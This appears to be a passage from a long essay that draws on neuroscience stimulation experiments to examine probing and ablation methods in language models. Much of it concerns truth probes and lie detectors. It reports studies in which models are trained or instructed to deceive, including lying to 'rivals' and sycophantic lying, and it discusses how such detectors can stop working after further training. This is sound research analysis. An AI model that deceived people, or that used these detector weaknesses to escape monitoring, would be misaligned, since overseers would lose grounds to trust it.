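A stronger current directly activates a larger region. *Playing the electric light orchestra* (Cicmil and Krug, 2015) describes people who saw a spot of light when surgeons or researchers stimulated the surface of their visual cortex. With currents well above the minimum needed to produce a spot, people sometimes saw a second one, mirrored across the horizontal midline. One explanation is that the current had reached a neighbouring part of the cortex that represents the other half of the visual field.

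In MT, a current that reached many columns would activate neurons that favour opposite answers. Their effects on the monkey's bias would partly cancel, and the extra activity would make the real motion harder to detect. The curve would flatten rather than move sideways. If *β* fell from 0.1 to 0.05, for example, an unbiased monkey's accuracy with 20% of the dots moving together would fall from 88% to 73%. A researcher who measured only accuracy would find a large effect of stimulation, but this would be evidence of disruption, not of how the brain uses a particular direction signal. Researchers therefore estimate the shift and the slope separately. At the site where DeAngelis and Newsome found a shift equivalent to 38.7% of the dots, the slope did not change significantly.

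Researchers can use light to make neurons fire as well as to switch them off, and they can avoid activating every nearby neuron by giving a light-sensitive protein only to some. But mice also have light-sensitive cells in their eyes. In *Overcoming off-target optical stimulation-evoked cortical activity in the mouse brain in vivo*, Weiler, Velez-Fort and Margrie (2024) placed an optical fibre in the visual cortex of four mice without the added protein and recorded from the visual cortex on the other side, about 4 millimetres away. In darkness, between 18% and 37% of the recorded units responded, depending on the colour and strength of the light. Even the weakest light, which was within the range experimenters commonly use, increased the average firing rate.

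The researchers had covered the mice's eyes and sealed the skull, so the light most likely travelled through the brain to the back of the eye. The responses also began too late to be caused by direct heating of the tissue. A dim grey screen in front of the mice, which makes the retina less sensitive, nearly eliminated the responses to blue and orange light. With the strongest red light, it reduced the share of responding units from 35% to 3%, still slightly above the false-positive rate.

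Stray light can also affect experiments that aren't about vision, because activity in the visual cortex can spread to other areas, and a mouse might learn to treat a flash as a cue. Weiler and colleagues recommend repeating each experiment in animals without the added protein, whichever brain area is being studied. Any effect that remains in those animals cannot depend on the neurons the researchers meant to control.

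### Patterns the brain does not produce

Neurons influence one another and share inputs, so only some combinations of activity normally occur. Jazayeri and Afraz call the combinations that occur during a task the intrinsic manifold. If two neurons always fire at equal rates, for example, the manifold contains (10, 10), (20, 20) and (30, 30), but not (30, 10). Stimulating the first neuron alone can produce (30, 10). The animal's response to this unfamiliar state may not show how its brain interprets the usual ones.

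Jazayeri and Afraz compare the brain to a clock. Someone who wants to find out what a cogwheel does should turn the whole wheel, because moving its atoms separately would break it. For neurons, this means changing activity along the manifold, such as moving the two neurons in the example together from (10, 10) to (20, 20). But a third neuron that normally fires in step with them would still be at 10. No experiment can change one group of neurons independently of the rest and also preserve all of its usual relationships with them. Researchers can at best make the pattern natural within the group they are studying.

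MT is well suited to stimulation experiments because neighbouring neurons prefer the same direction, so driving them together resembles the effect of real motion. Consistent with this, Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) found that stimulating MT made monkeys faster to choose the neurons' preferred direction and slower to choose the opposite one, as extra motion in the preferred direction would.

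The same method works less well where the pattern of neural activity is more complicated. Cicmil and Krug describe one experiment in which stimulating a face-selective area in people produced either no sensation or a simple spot of light, although other researchers have evoked face-related hallucinations from similar areas. Making all the neurons near an electrode fire may not recreate the pattern that a face would evoke, so a null result in such an area is weak evidence that the brain doesn't use the area's face signal.

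### What neurons can do and what they normally do

Stimulation can also reveal a connection that the brain does not use in the task. For example, a neuron might excite the circuit for answering "left" but fire at the same rate whichever way the dots move. Stimulating it would produce more "left" answers, although its normal activity never helps the animal tell left from right. Recording would rule out this case, since direction could not be decoded from the neuron. But a neuron might carry a direction signal and still not affect the answer, because other neurons that normally fire with it cancel its effect. Stimulating it alone could then change the answer, because the other neurons would not be firing to cancel the effect.

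Animals can also learn to use activity that would otherwise have no such effect on their behaviour. Cicmil and Krug describe monkeys that learned to report when a current was stimulating their visual cortex. For areas beyond V1, the monkeys apparently needed training specifically to detect the current. Their success shows that activity in these areas can control a response after training, but not what the areas contribute to ordinary vision.

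### Controls

Newsome and colleagues used a current low enough that, according to earlier measurements, it directly activated only neurons within about 0.085 millimetres of the electrode tip. They also checked whether the effects were local. In one case, two sites only 0.25 millimetres apart preferred opposite directions, and stimulating them biased the monkey's choices in opposite directions. A current that spread widely through MT would have had much the same effect at both sites. Impulses that travel backwards along axons are harder to rule out, because distant neurons connected to a column might share its preferred direction.

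They also moved the dots to a part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons did not serve, which greatly reduced or eliminated the effect. The current was therefore not just making the monkey favour one answer regardless of what it saw. It is also unlikely to have affected eye movements directly, since the preferred directions and the eye movements the monkey made to report them both varied widely from site to site.

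Hanks and colleagues used a different test for an effect on eye movements. On some trials, they showed a single target, and the monkey simply had to look at it when told to. The current did not change how quickly the monkey did this, so it probably did not affect the monkeys' decisions simply by speeding or slowing their eye movements.

A prediction about the size of an effect is less likely to be right by chance than a prediction about its direction. Hanks and colleagues used a model in which the brain adds up noisy evidence until the total reaches a bound for one answer or the other. If MT supplies the evidence, stimulating it adds a little to the total at every moment. If LIP holds the total, stimulating it moves the total closer to one bound by a fixed amount.

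In one monkey, MT stimulation had about the same effect as 10% more of the dots moving together, which raises the firing rate of a typical MT neuron by about 5 impulses per second. The researchers assumed that the current would raise LIP firing by the same amount. LIP neurons fired about 42 times per second at the start of a decision and 69 at the end, a rise of 27, so 5 extra impulses per second would cover 18.5% of the distance to the bound. The estimate from behaviour was 16.9%. With no overall motion and two equally distant bounds, a head start of this size would raise the proportion of choices for the favoured target from 50% to about 58%.

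The close match is partly luck, because nobody had measured how much the current changed LIP firing, and Hanks and colleagues call the exercise speculative. The model still explains why stimulation affected choices much less in LIP than in MT, even though LIP activity predicts choices better. It also shows that the size of a stimulation effect is a poor measure of an area's importance, because the effect depends on where in the process the area acts.

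Pairing stimulation with inactivation or permanent damage tests whether the behaviour also depends on the area. After Newsome and colleagues destroyed small parts of MT with a toxin, monkeys needed three to eight times as many dots moving together to judge direction on the affected side of the visual field. The damage did not impair motion judgments on the other side or judgments of the orientation of faint stripes. The monkey with the clearest results recovered within a week, but another that lost all of MT on one side had a lasting, though smaller, impairment.

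The damage and stimulation results each count against an alternative explanation of the other. Damaging MT could impair motion judgments if MT provided only a general input that another area needs, but that would not explain why stimulating different columns favours different directions. Stimulation could work through connections that the monkey does not normally use, but then destroying MT should not have impaired its judgments. Together with recordings showing that individual MT neurons were about as sensitive to motion as the monkey itself, these results make a strong case that the monkeys used MT's direction signals. The case applies mainly to tasks like this one, because Newsome and colleagues deliberately chose a display that suited MT neurons and gave other visual mechanisms little useful information.

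## Probing language models for truth and what high accuracy leaves open

A truth probe's accuracy depends on the probe and its training examples as well as the language model. Even when the model carries information about truth, its output may not depend on that information.

### What the probe adds

A probe can score well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this effect in ELMo, a language model from 2018. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from its activation. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary was given a random part of speech that it kept wherever it appeared. "Dog" might always count as an adverb. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its label.

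A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real parts of speech and 71.2% accurate on the random ones. A more flexible probe, with a hidden layer, scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe but only 4.5 for the flexible one. Because the flexible probe could learn almost any labelling of the vocabulary, its accuracy on the real parts of speech was weak evidence about what ELMo encodes.

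Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). The first layer's small advantage in accuracy may arise because a probe can easily recognise individual words there.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but in the control task it always has the same label, so memorisation is the best strategy. The objection limits what selectivity measures, and researchers now design controls around the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning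 will work when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other. Researchers could train similar controls for a truth probe by shuffling the labels among statements on the same topic.

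Another way to measure the probe's contribution is to apply it to a network that has learned nothing. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, take their title from an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many voxels without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has a similar problem, since many of its methods give plausible results on networks with random weights. They propose comparing each result with results from *B* random networks of the same design:

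*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (*B* + 1)

In a test on BERT, a language model from Google, probes judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. Probes on every layer easily beat random guessing, but no layer did significantly better than 20 random versions of BERT. A random network still passes on some information about which words a review contains, and a word such as "terrible" is often enough to classify the review. The test was coarse, however. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a single random network that matched BERT by chance would push the result above the usual threshold of 0.05. BERT's advantage over the random versions did grow in the later layers.

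Truth probes have done better on this kind of comparison. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and trained four types of probe on statements about which class an animal belongs to. The AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for all four probes on the trained model. We would expect this gap if truth depends on how a subject and an attribute fit together, because single words do not reveal that and a linear probe cannot compute it. The separation between true and false statements comes from what the network learned, but the comparison does not show whether its later layers use that separation.

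A probe's training can also make a model appear to contain knowledge that its answers don't reflect. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared probes with the answers of two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. On one set of true and false claims, GPT-J's answers were 50.4% accurate and the probe's were 71.0%. On two of the three datasets, however, the probe and the model rarely contradicted each other with high confidence. Most of the probe's advantage came from better-calibrated judgments on uncertain cases. These findings count against interpreting such gaps as a kind of deception, as some researchers had.

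The comparison was also uneven, because the probe had learned from many labelled examples and the model had received none. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on correct question-answer pairs, its answers were more accurate than the probe's on two datasets, by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points, and less accurate on the third, by 1.7. Much of what looks like hidden knowledge may therefore be information that the model does not use in its answers without further training.

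### Information the task does not need

A network can encode information that is useless for its task. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) showed this with small networks trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Every main verb in the training set was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes of the networks' activations could still distinguish past from present tense in new sentences.

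After training in which tense was useless, one network gave a probing accuracy for tense of 82.8%, compared with 82.9% after training on ordinary sentences (chance was 50%). Most of the information about tense came from word vectors trained earlier on other text. With random starting vectors, the figures fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, so the network still carried some information about tense, and about as much when tense was useless as when it was trained on ordinary sentences.

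Ravichander and colleagues also created an artificial task without tense or other features of real language. The network read two strings of letters and judged whether they began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. The researchers inserted a *c* into a random half of the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could detect it well above chance. When they gave the network smaller activation vectors, probes detected the *c* less accurately, while performance on the task stayed about the same. A network may therefore keep irrelevant information simply because it has room for it.

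Each of these networks learned one narrow task. It is much harder to show that truth is useless to a large language model, because the model learns to predict all kinds of text and almost any property might help with some of it. The experiments still show that a probe can decode a property the network does not need.

### One truth direction or many

Different probes can also find different truth directions in the same model. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, finds a direction without being told which statements are true. It turns each question into a pair of texts, one answering "yes" and the other "no", and trains a probe to give them probabilities *p*₊ and *p*₋ that minimise

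(*p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1)² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to nearly 1, as they should if exactly one answer is true. The second is small when at least one probability is close to 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.4 and 0.4 give 0.20. The formula contains no term for truth, so a probe can achieve a low loss by tracking any property that one answer has and the other lacks.

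Later experiments found that many different directions can separate true from false with similar accuracy. Researchers ran the search 20 times on a question-answering model, each time requiring the new direction to be orthogonal (at right angles) to all the earlier ones, and average accuracy fell only slightly. Even probes with random weights averaged 75% on some easy datasets when the researchers could choose which side of the boundary to call "true". But deleting a single direction, the difference between the mean activations for true and false examples, reduced the accuracy of newly trained probes to about 50%.

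These findings are compatible. Suppose an activation has two entries, each 3 higher on average for true statements than for false ones, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. The probes (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, and each has an AUROC of about 0.98. Both detect part of the same shift, which runs along (1, 1). Deleting that direction leaves only the difference between the entries, which has the same average for true and false statements. So 20 accurate orthogonal probes are not evidence of 20 separate truth signals. They do show that accuracy cannot identify the direction the model uses, because a later layer might use only the first entry.

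Probes for different kinds of truth overlap but are not identical. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose that some truth directions work across nearly all subjects, some work in only one, and many fall in between. They trained a probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for each of five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgments. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind and transferred well to the other four.

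Probes trained on the other kinds of truth failed to transfer to cases where the model was trying to please a user, scoring only about 0.55. Ying and colleagues collected these cases by asking the model science questions, then asking them again after a supposedly expert user had suggested an answer. They counted it as sycophantic lying when the model dropped its original answer for the user's. The probes did about as badly when a prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. In that test, the researchers counted true statements as lies because they broke the user's expectations. A probe that followed literal truth would have scored near 0, and one that followed the user's expectations would have scored near 1, so these probes did not clearly track either.

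A single probe trained on all the datasets together performed well on every one of them. Poor transfer therefore does not prove that a general truth direction is missing, since a probe trained on one kind of statement may simply fail to find it. Ying and colleagues could predict transfer almost perfectly from

*w*ₐᵀΣ*w*ᵦ / (√(*w*ₐᵀΣ*w*ₐ) √(*w*ᵦᵀΣ*w*ᵦ))

where *w*ₐ and *w*ᵦ are the weights of two probes and Σ is the covariance of the test activations. This quantity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. It explained 98% of the variation in transfer, while the ordinary cosine similarity between the probes explained 56%. In the example with two entries, the orthogonal probes have a cosine similarity of 0, but their scores have a correlation of about 0.69 when half the statements are true. Comparing the angles of two probes can therefore make them look much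 more different than they are in use.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that truth directions also depend on the layer and the task. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, and repeated the experiments on three other models. Their six factual tasks ranged from placing a city in a country to checking how many cities on a list belonged to each of two countries. Three arithmetic tasks used equations with one, two or three operations. They trained a separate probe for each task at every layer.

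Probes were nearly perfect on simple facts from the early or middle layers onward, while arithmetic truth became decodable only in much later layers. But high accuracy at an early layer was misleading. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones such as "The city of Boston is not in Australia", as would happen if it detected whether the city and country belonged together but did not account for "not". The same kind of probe handled negation well in the middle layers.

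Bao and colleagues found that transfer to negated statements also depends on the model. Probes transferred on none of six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The failures with negation that Levinstein and Herrmann reported in older models may therefore be due as much to those models as to the probes.

Probes also did worse on harder statements that contained no negation. In Poulis and colleagues' tests, a probe trained and tested on counting cities in lists of two had an AUROC of about 1.0, compared with about 0.75 for lists of five. Most of the drop came when the list grew from two cities to three. They conclude that truth directions are reliable mainly when a model can judge a statement by recalling facts. The model may also have failed to work out the right count, in which case there would be no correct judgment for a probe to find.

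Putting "Is the following correct?" before each statement changed the directions again. Probes trained on arithmetic often failed on simple facts without the question, but transferred almost perfectly with it. A model may process a statement differently when it has to judge it than when it only reads it, so directions found during reading may not be the ones that drive the model's answers.

A probe's judgments also depend on how the researcher defines truth. In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) trained probes on sixteen models to separate true statements from all others, including statements about invented places and words. They then relabelled the invented statements as true and retrained the probes. This reversed up to 40% of the probes' judgments about word definitions. Relabelling statements from well-known fiction reversed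 at most 8.2%. Relabelling left the models' activations unchanged, so the reversals came entirely from the probes.

### When the true answer is also the expected one

A probe cannot separate two properties that always agree in its training examples. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows that this can badly mislead someone looking for deception. In Jayabahu's game, the prompt gives the model a secret value of 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell allies the true value and rivals the opposite. It answers with a letter, and the prompt assigns new letters to 0 and 1 on every trial, so a probe for the value cannot succeed just by detecting which letter the model is about to write.

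With allies, the true value and the prescribed answer are always the same. A researcher who trains a probe only on allies may call it a truth probe, but the labels would be exactly the same for a prescribed-answer probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With rivals, the two labels are always opposite, so every pair of trials that the probe ranks correctly for truth, it ranks incorrectly for the prescribed answer. Its two AUROCs must therefore add up to 1:

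AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1 − AUROC(truth)

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite, until it answered every rival falsely. A final-layer probe trained only on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. Since the prescribed answer to a rival was the opposite of the truth, the same probe had an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both ally and rival trials, with the true value as the label, had an AUROC of 1.000 for truth on the same activations.

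| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on allies | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained with rewards | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with rewards | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained with rewards | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, told to deceive rivals | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, gave every rival the same value | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
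| Mistral-7B, gave every rival the same value | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The second probe shows that the score of 0.006 does not mean the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. But that probe also had about twice as many training examples, including labelled deception, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. The probe trained on allies did follow truth fairly well in the last two models, which did not base their answers to rivals on the true value. When labels are perfectly aliased, the training examples do not determine which property the probe follows, so the result depends on other features of the model and on the fitting procedure.

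The two probes had a cosine similarity between 0.53 and 0.59 at the final layer of four models, so the second was not just the first with its sign reversed, which would give a similarity of −1. The second probe also could not have computed the true value by combining the prescribed answer with the user's role. The true value equals the prescribed answer for allies and its opposite for rivals, and no weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the role can represent that.

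However, the prompt stated the secret value, so the probe may have been detecting a copy of the input. In a harder version, the model had to infer the value from a comparison, such as which of two queues was longer. A probe trained on allies and rivals performed at chance up to layer 16 of Gemma-2-9B and scored 1.000 in later layers. A similar probe had scored 1.000 by layer 4 when the prompt stated the value, which suggests that in the harder version the model was computing the value rather than copying it. But this model was only following an instruction to deceive, and it deceived rivals about 55% of the time in one set of trials. Three attempts to train a model to play the harder version using rewards failed, so there is no equally clear result for a model that reliably lies about something it has inferred.

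### The danger of refitting

Jayabahu found a related problem with training a new probe for each condition. Without changing the model's weights, Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 instructions about how to treat rivals. When a separate probe was trained on ally trials for each of 14 instructions, AUROCs for truth on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained on ally trials under the remaining instruction and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on rival trials for all 14.

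Under one instruction, the newly trained probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986 on the same trials. Both probes had correctly classified every ally trial in the test set, so testing them on more examples of the same kind would not have revealed the difference. Two instructions produced almost the same rate of deception (80.3% and 80.5%), but their newly trained probes scored 0.998 and 0.080. A researcher who compared those two scores might conclude that one instruction had inverted the model's truth signal, when most of the difference came from the probes.

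A frozen probe can miss information that a new probe finds. When Jayabahu took a probe trained with allies and rivals on the stated value and applied it to the version where the model had to infer the value, its score fell as low as 0.282, while a new probe reached 1.000. Researchers need both to know what changed in a model, because a frozen probe tests whether one particular direction still works and a new probe tests whether the information is still linearly decodable.

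Ying and colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. Probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 before this training, but only 0.62 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.59 in the 8-billion-parameter one afterwards. Ying and colleagues suggest that the training moves sycophantic lying away from other kinds of truth in the model's activations. This may be right, but they trained new probes for each model, so some of the decline could come from differences between the probes.

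### Whether Jayabahu's models used the decoded value

A model that gives rivals the wrong value every time must use the right value somewhere to determine which value is wrong. But it might read the right value in an early layer, compute the opposite, and leave the original in the residual stream. A probe at the final layer would then recover a value that the model no longer uses.

Jayabahu tested this by adding the probe's direction to the activations during a run. In the Gemma model that deceived every rival, the direction from the probe trained on both groups produced at most 2 truthful answers in 1,000, even when the added vector was 1.35 times as long as a typical activation. Without the added vector, this model never told rivals the truth, so a direction that made it less truthful would have had no visible effect (a floor effect).

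The Gemma model that was only following instructions told rivals the truth about 21% of the time, which left more room for steering to change the rate. On trials where the true value was 1, steering along the same probe's direction at layer 32, with different strengths and signs, produced truthful answers between 37% and 52% of the time. Steering along the direction from the probe trained only on allies produced a range of 16% to 93%, although that probe was much worse at detecting the truth with rivals. When the true value was 0, the model never told rivals the truth without steering, so steering could not lower the rate in these trials either.

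Even a large effect would be hard to interpret. Jayabahu added the same vector on every trial, whatever the true value was. A vector that favours the answer "1" will make the model more truthful when the value is 1 and less truthful when it is 0. The direction from the probe trained on allies had this effect in runs without a floor. This could happen because the direction carries the model's information about the true value, or because it only biases the answer.

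Deleting the directions was also inconclusive, because newly trained probes could still recover the value from what was left. Replacing the whole activation with one from another trial reversed the model's answers, so something at that position affects them, but the replacement changes every property of the activation at once. The experiments therefore do not show whether the model used the value that the best probe decoded.

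### Whether a lie detector needs a used signal

A developer who wants a warning when a model lies may only need a signal that reliably accompanies lying, whether or not the signal contributes to the lie. Similarly, in Zatka-Haas and colleagues' experiments, activity in the touch area of a mouse's cortex helped predict movement, even though mice moved just as often with that area silenced.

Ying and colleagues give some support to this view. They steered the 8-billion-parameter Llama along several truth directions and measured the ratio of its probability for correct answers to its probability for incorrect ones on factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised this ratio by about 5% on average, while a general truth direction lowered it by about 7%. They suggest that general directions may be good enough for monitoring even if they don't steer the model. The effects were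 small, though, and the questions were all factual, which favoured directions trained on facts. The general direction also had to cover sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy lowered the ratio even more.

Jayabahu reports that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions and achieved AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on new examples of strategic deception. But *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found that probes from the same work scored very unevenly across a wider set of tests, and Ying and colleagues found that both earlier probes and their own failed on sycophantic lying. The probes may rely on a correlate of one kind of lie that is absent in another.

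There is also a reason to expect a correlate to fail over time. Training changes each weight according to how the weight affects the model's errors. For the weights that produce a signal *s*, this effect through the signal is

(change in error per unit of *s*) × (change in *s* per unit of weight)

If nothing in the network uses the signal, changing it has no effect on the loss, so training doesn't correct updates that damage the signal while improving something else. Damaging a signal that the model does use makes its answers worse, so further training tends to restore the signal or replace it with something that does the same job. The difference is greatest if developers train a model against its own lie detector, because the model could lose an unused signal without getting worse at its task.

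Jayabahu cites one study in which average probe scores on unfamiliar material fell below chance after further training with rewards. The training had not targeted the probes, so the decline is consistent with the idea that ordinary training can break a correlate of truth, but does not confirm it. A score below chance still contains information about truth, with the sign reversed, and Jayabahu's game produces such scores while the true value remains perfectly decodable. Nobody has shown that the signals in the study were unused before they failed, or that used signals would have lasted longer.

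Training that does nothing to preserve a signal may not remove it either. Most of the useless information about tense in Ravichander and colleagues' networks came from earlier training and survived. Further training of a large language model is often brief compared with its original training, so an unused signal might survive it.

A detector can stop working even if the model still uses the information being detected. The model can store that information along a different direction, where an old probe will miss it, or begin to use it for a different purpose. In Jayabahu's game, the model needs the true value both to inform allies and to mislead rivals, so finding that it uses the value would not show which it was doing. To distinguish them, a detector would have to compare the value with the model's answer.

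A correlate can therefore be enough to detect the kinds of lie that developers have already collected, provided they retest the detector whenever they train the model further. These tests need labelled examples of the model lying, as did the probe that recovered the truth in Jayabahu's game, and developers may not have such examples from a model that has never been caught lying. Knowing that the model depends on the signal would be most valuable in that situation, because it would give some reason to trust the detector on lies that nobody has yet been able to check.

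## Removing the decoded signal from a language model

Muscimol silences every signal in a brain area at once, but in a language model researchers can remove a single direction from the activations and leave the rest unchanged. They take a direction that carries the signal and scale it to length 1. During a run, they measure how far the activation *h* extends along this direction, *v*, and subtract that part:

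*h*′ = *h* − (*v* · *h*)*v*

If *h* = (3, 1) and *v* = (0.6, 0.8), then *v* · *h* = 2.6, and subtracting 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) from *h* leaves *h*′ = (1.44, −1.08). For any *h*, the result has no component along *v*, so that direction no longer distinguishes one input from another. The remaining layers then run on *h*′, and the researchers compare the model's behaviour with and without the removal.

Later layers can write the signal back into the residual stream, so researchers often repeat the subtraction at every layer. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) subtracted a direction linked to responses it classed as derailed at all 80 layers of a model. Derailed responses fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one test and from 23 to 5 in another. Removing a random direction left 19 and 23 derailed responses, so disturbing the activations does not by itself explain the effect.

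The result can also depend on where in a layer the experimenter removes the signal. An attention step computes vectors called queries and keys from the residual stream, then compares them to determine which earlier tokens to use. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found that removing probe directions from the residual stream had only weak effects on attention, while removing them from the queries and keys had large effects. An experimenter who tried only the residual stream might have concluded that attention hardly used these directions.

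### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced removal as a test of whether a model uses what a probe can decode. They trained a linear classifier to predict a grammatical property from BERT's activations, projected out the directions the classifier used, and trained another classifier on what remained. They repeated this until a new classifier did no better than always guessing the most common label. Then they used BERT to predict words from the altered activations.

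With its final layer intact, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. This is an easy task, because the word was visible in the input. The table gives all results as percentages:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the most common label | Word prediction after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
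| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

Probe accuracy had almost no correlation (0.085) with how much removing the information about a property harmed the model's performance. Six properties are too few to show that the two are unrelated, and the number of directions removed varied from 22 to 738. For grammatical relations, removing 738 random directions did nearly as much harm as removing the decoded ones, so most of the harm may have come from the amount of activation removed. The results for phrase boundaries are clearer, because a probe could decode them well and removing that information did no harm.

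Even so, BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Removing the signal for phrase starts from the final layer lowered its accuracy at guessing hidden words by 0.8 points, and removing the signal for phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, slightly more than removing random directions did. Removing these signals from some middle layers lowered accuracy more, so a signal that has little effect in a network's final layer may still be used earlier.

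The results for part of speech are an example of positive evidence that a model uses a decoded signal. After the removal, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with words such as "rotate", "say" and "final". Out of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT replaced 3,982 with nouns or verbs, up from 200 before the removal. This meets Harding's requirement that performance get worse in an expected way, because a model without part-of-speech information should put words of the wrong type into a sentence.

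### Complete and selective removal

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, set two standards for such experiments. A removal should be complete, leaving no information about the property, and selective, leaving other properties as they were. To measure both, they apply separately trained probes to the altered activations. For a property with two values, the completeness of a removal is

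1 − 2|*p* − 0.5|

where *p* is the probability that the new probe gives to one of the values. If the probe is still 90% confident that a subject is singular, completeness is only 0.2.

Researchers tested several methods on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door", where the verb depends on whether the subject is singular. The method from *Amnesic Probing*, which deletes this information, scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity in the final layer. Another method used the same classifiers to switch the subject between singular and plural, and scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity.

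Canby and colleagues suggest that deletion scores poorly because no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural. The altered activation therefore matches no real input, and a probe may respond to it unpredictably. If so, some of the low score comes from the probe rather than from information left behind. Deleting a truth signal could run into the same problem, since a factual statement is normally either true or false.

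The choice of direction also affects how much of the signal is removed. In the earlier example of two entries with correlated noise, true statements raise only the first entry, and the best probe has weights proportional to (1, −0.8). Projecting out that direction leaves part of the difference between true and false statements, and a new probe can still reach an AUROC of about 0.63. Projecting out the mean difference, (1, 0), leaves only the second entry, which is unrelated to truth. The most accurate probe therefore doesn't give the best direction to remove. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) recommends removing the mean difference, or using a related method called LEACE, because both should remove the target information more precisely than a series of classifiers.

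Jayabahu's attempts to delete the secret value in the game with allies and rivals show why researchers need to check that the signal is gone. Projecting out a single direction left the value perfectly decodable. Removing more directions at layer 32 of Gemma-2-9B lowered a new probe's score to about 0.6, close to the 0.58 that probes reached with shuffled labels, but the model still told allies the truth every time. At layer 24, the score never fell below 0.91. Even complete removal at one layer might not have shown whether the model used the value, because the value was in the prompt and later attention steps could have read it again.

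### The features of a truth direction

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, removed parts of a truth direction to find out which ones affect a model's answers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rebuilds each activation as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Each *d* is the fixed direction of one feature, and each *f* is how active that feature is on the current text. Training keeps most *f* values at zero, which is meant to make each feature correspond to something recognisable. The dictionary had 16,384 features. The researchers ablate a feature by subtracting its contribution, *f* times *d*, from the activation.

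Tiwari and colleagues instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer incorrectly when labeling factual statements "True" or "False". At layer 20, a truth probe still separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. They ranked the features first by how closely their directions matched the probe's weights, and then by how much a small change in each feature would alter the gap between the model's logits for "True" and "False". The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common, although fewer than one would be expected by chance.

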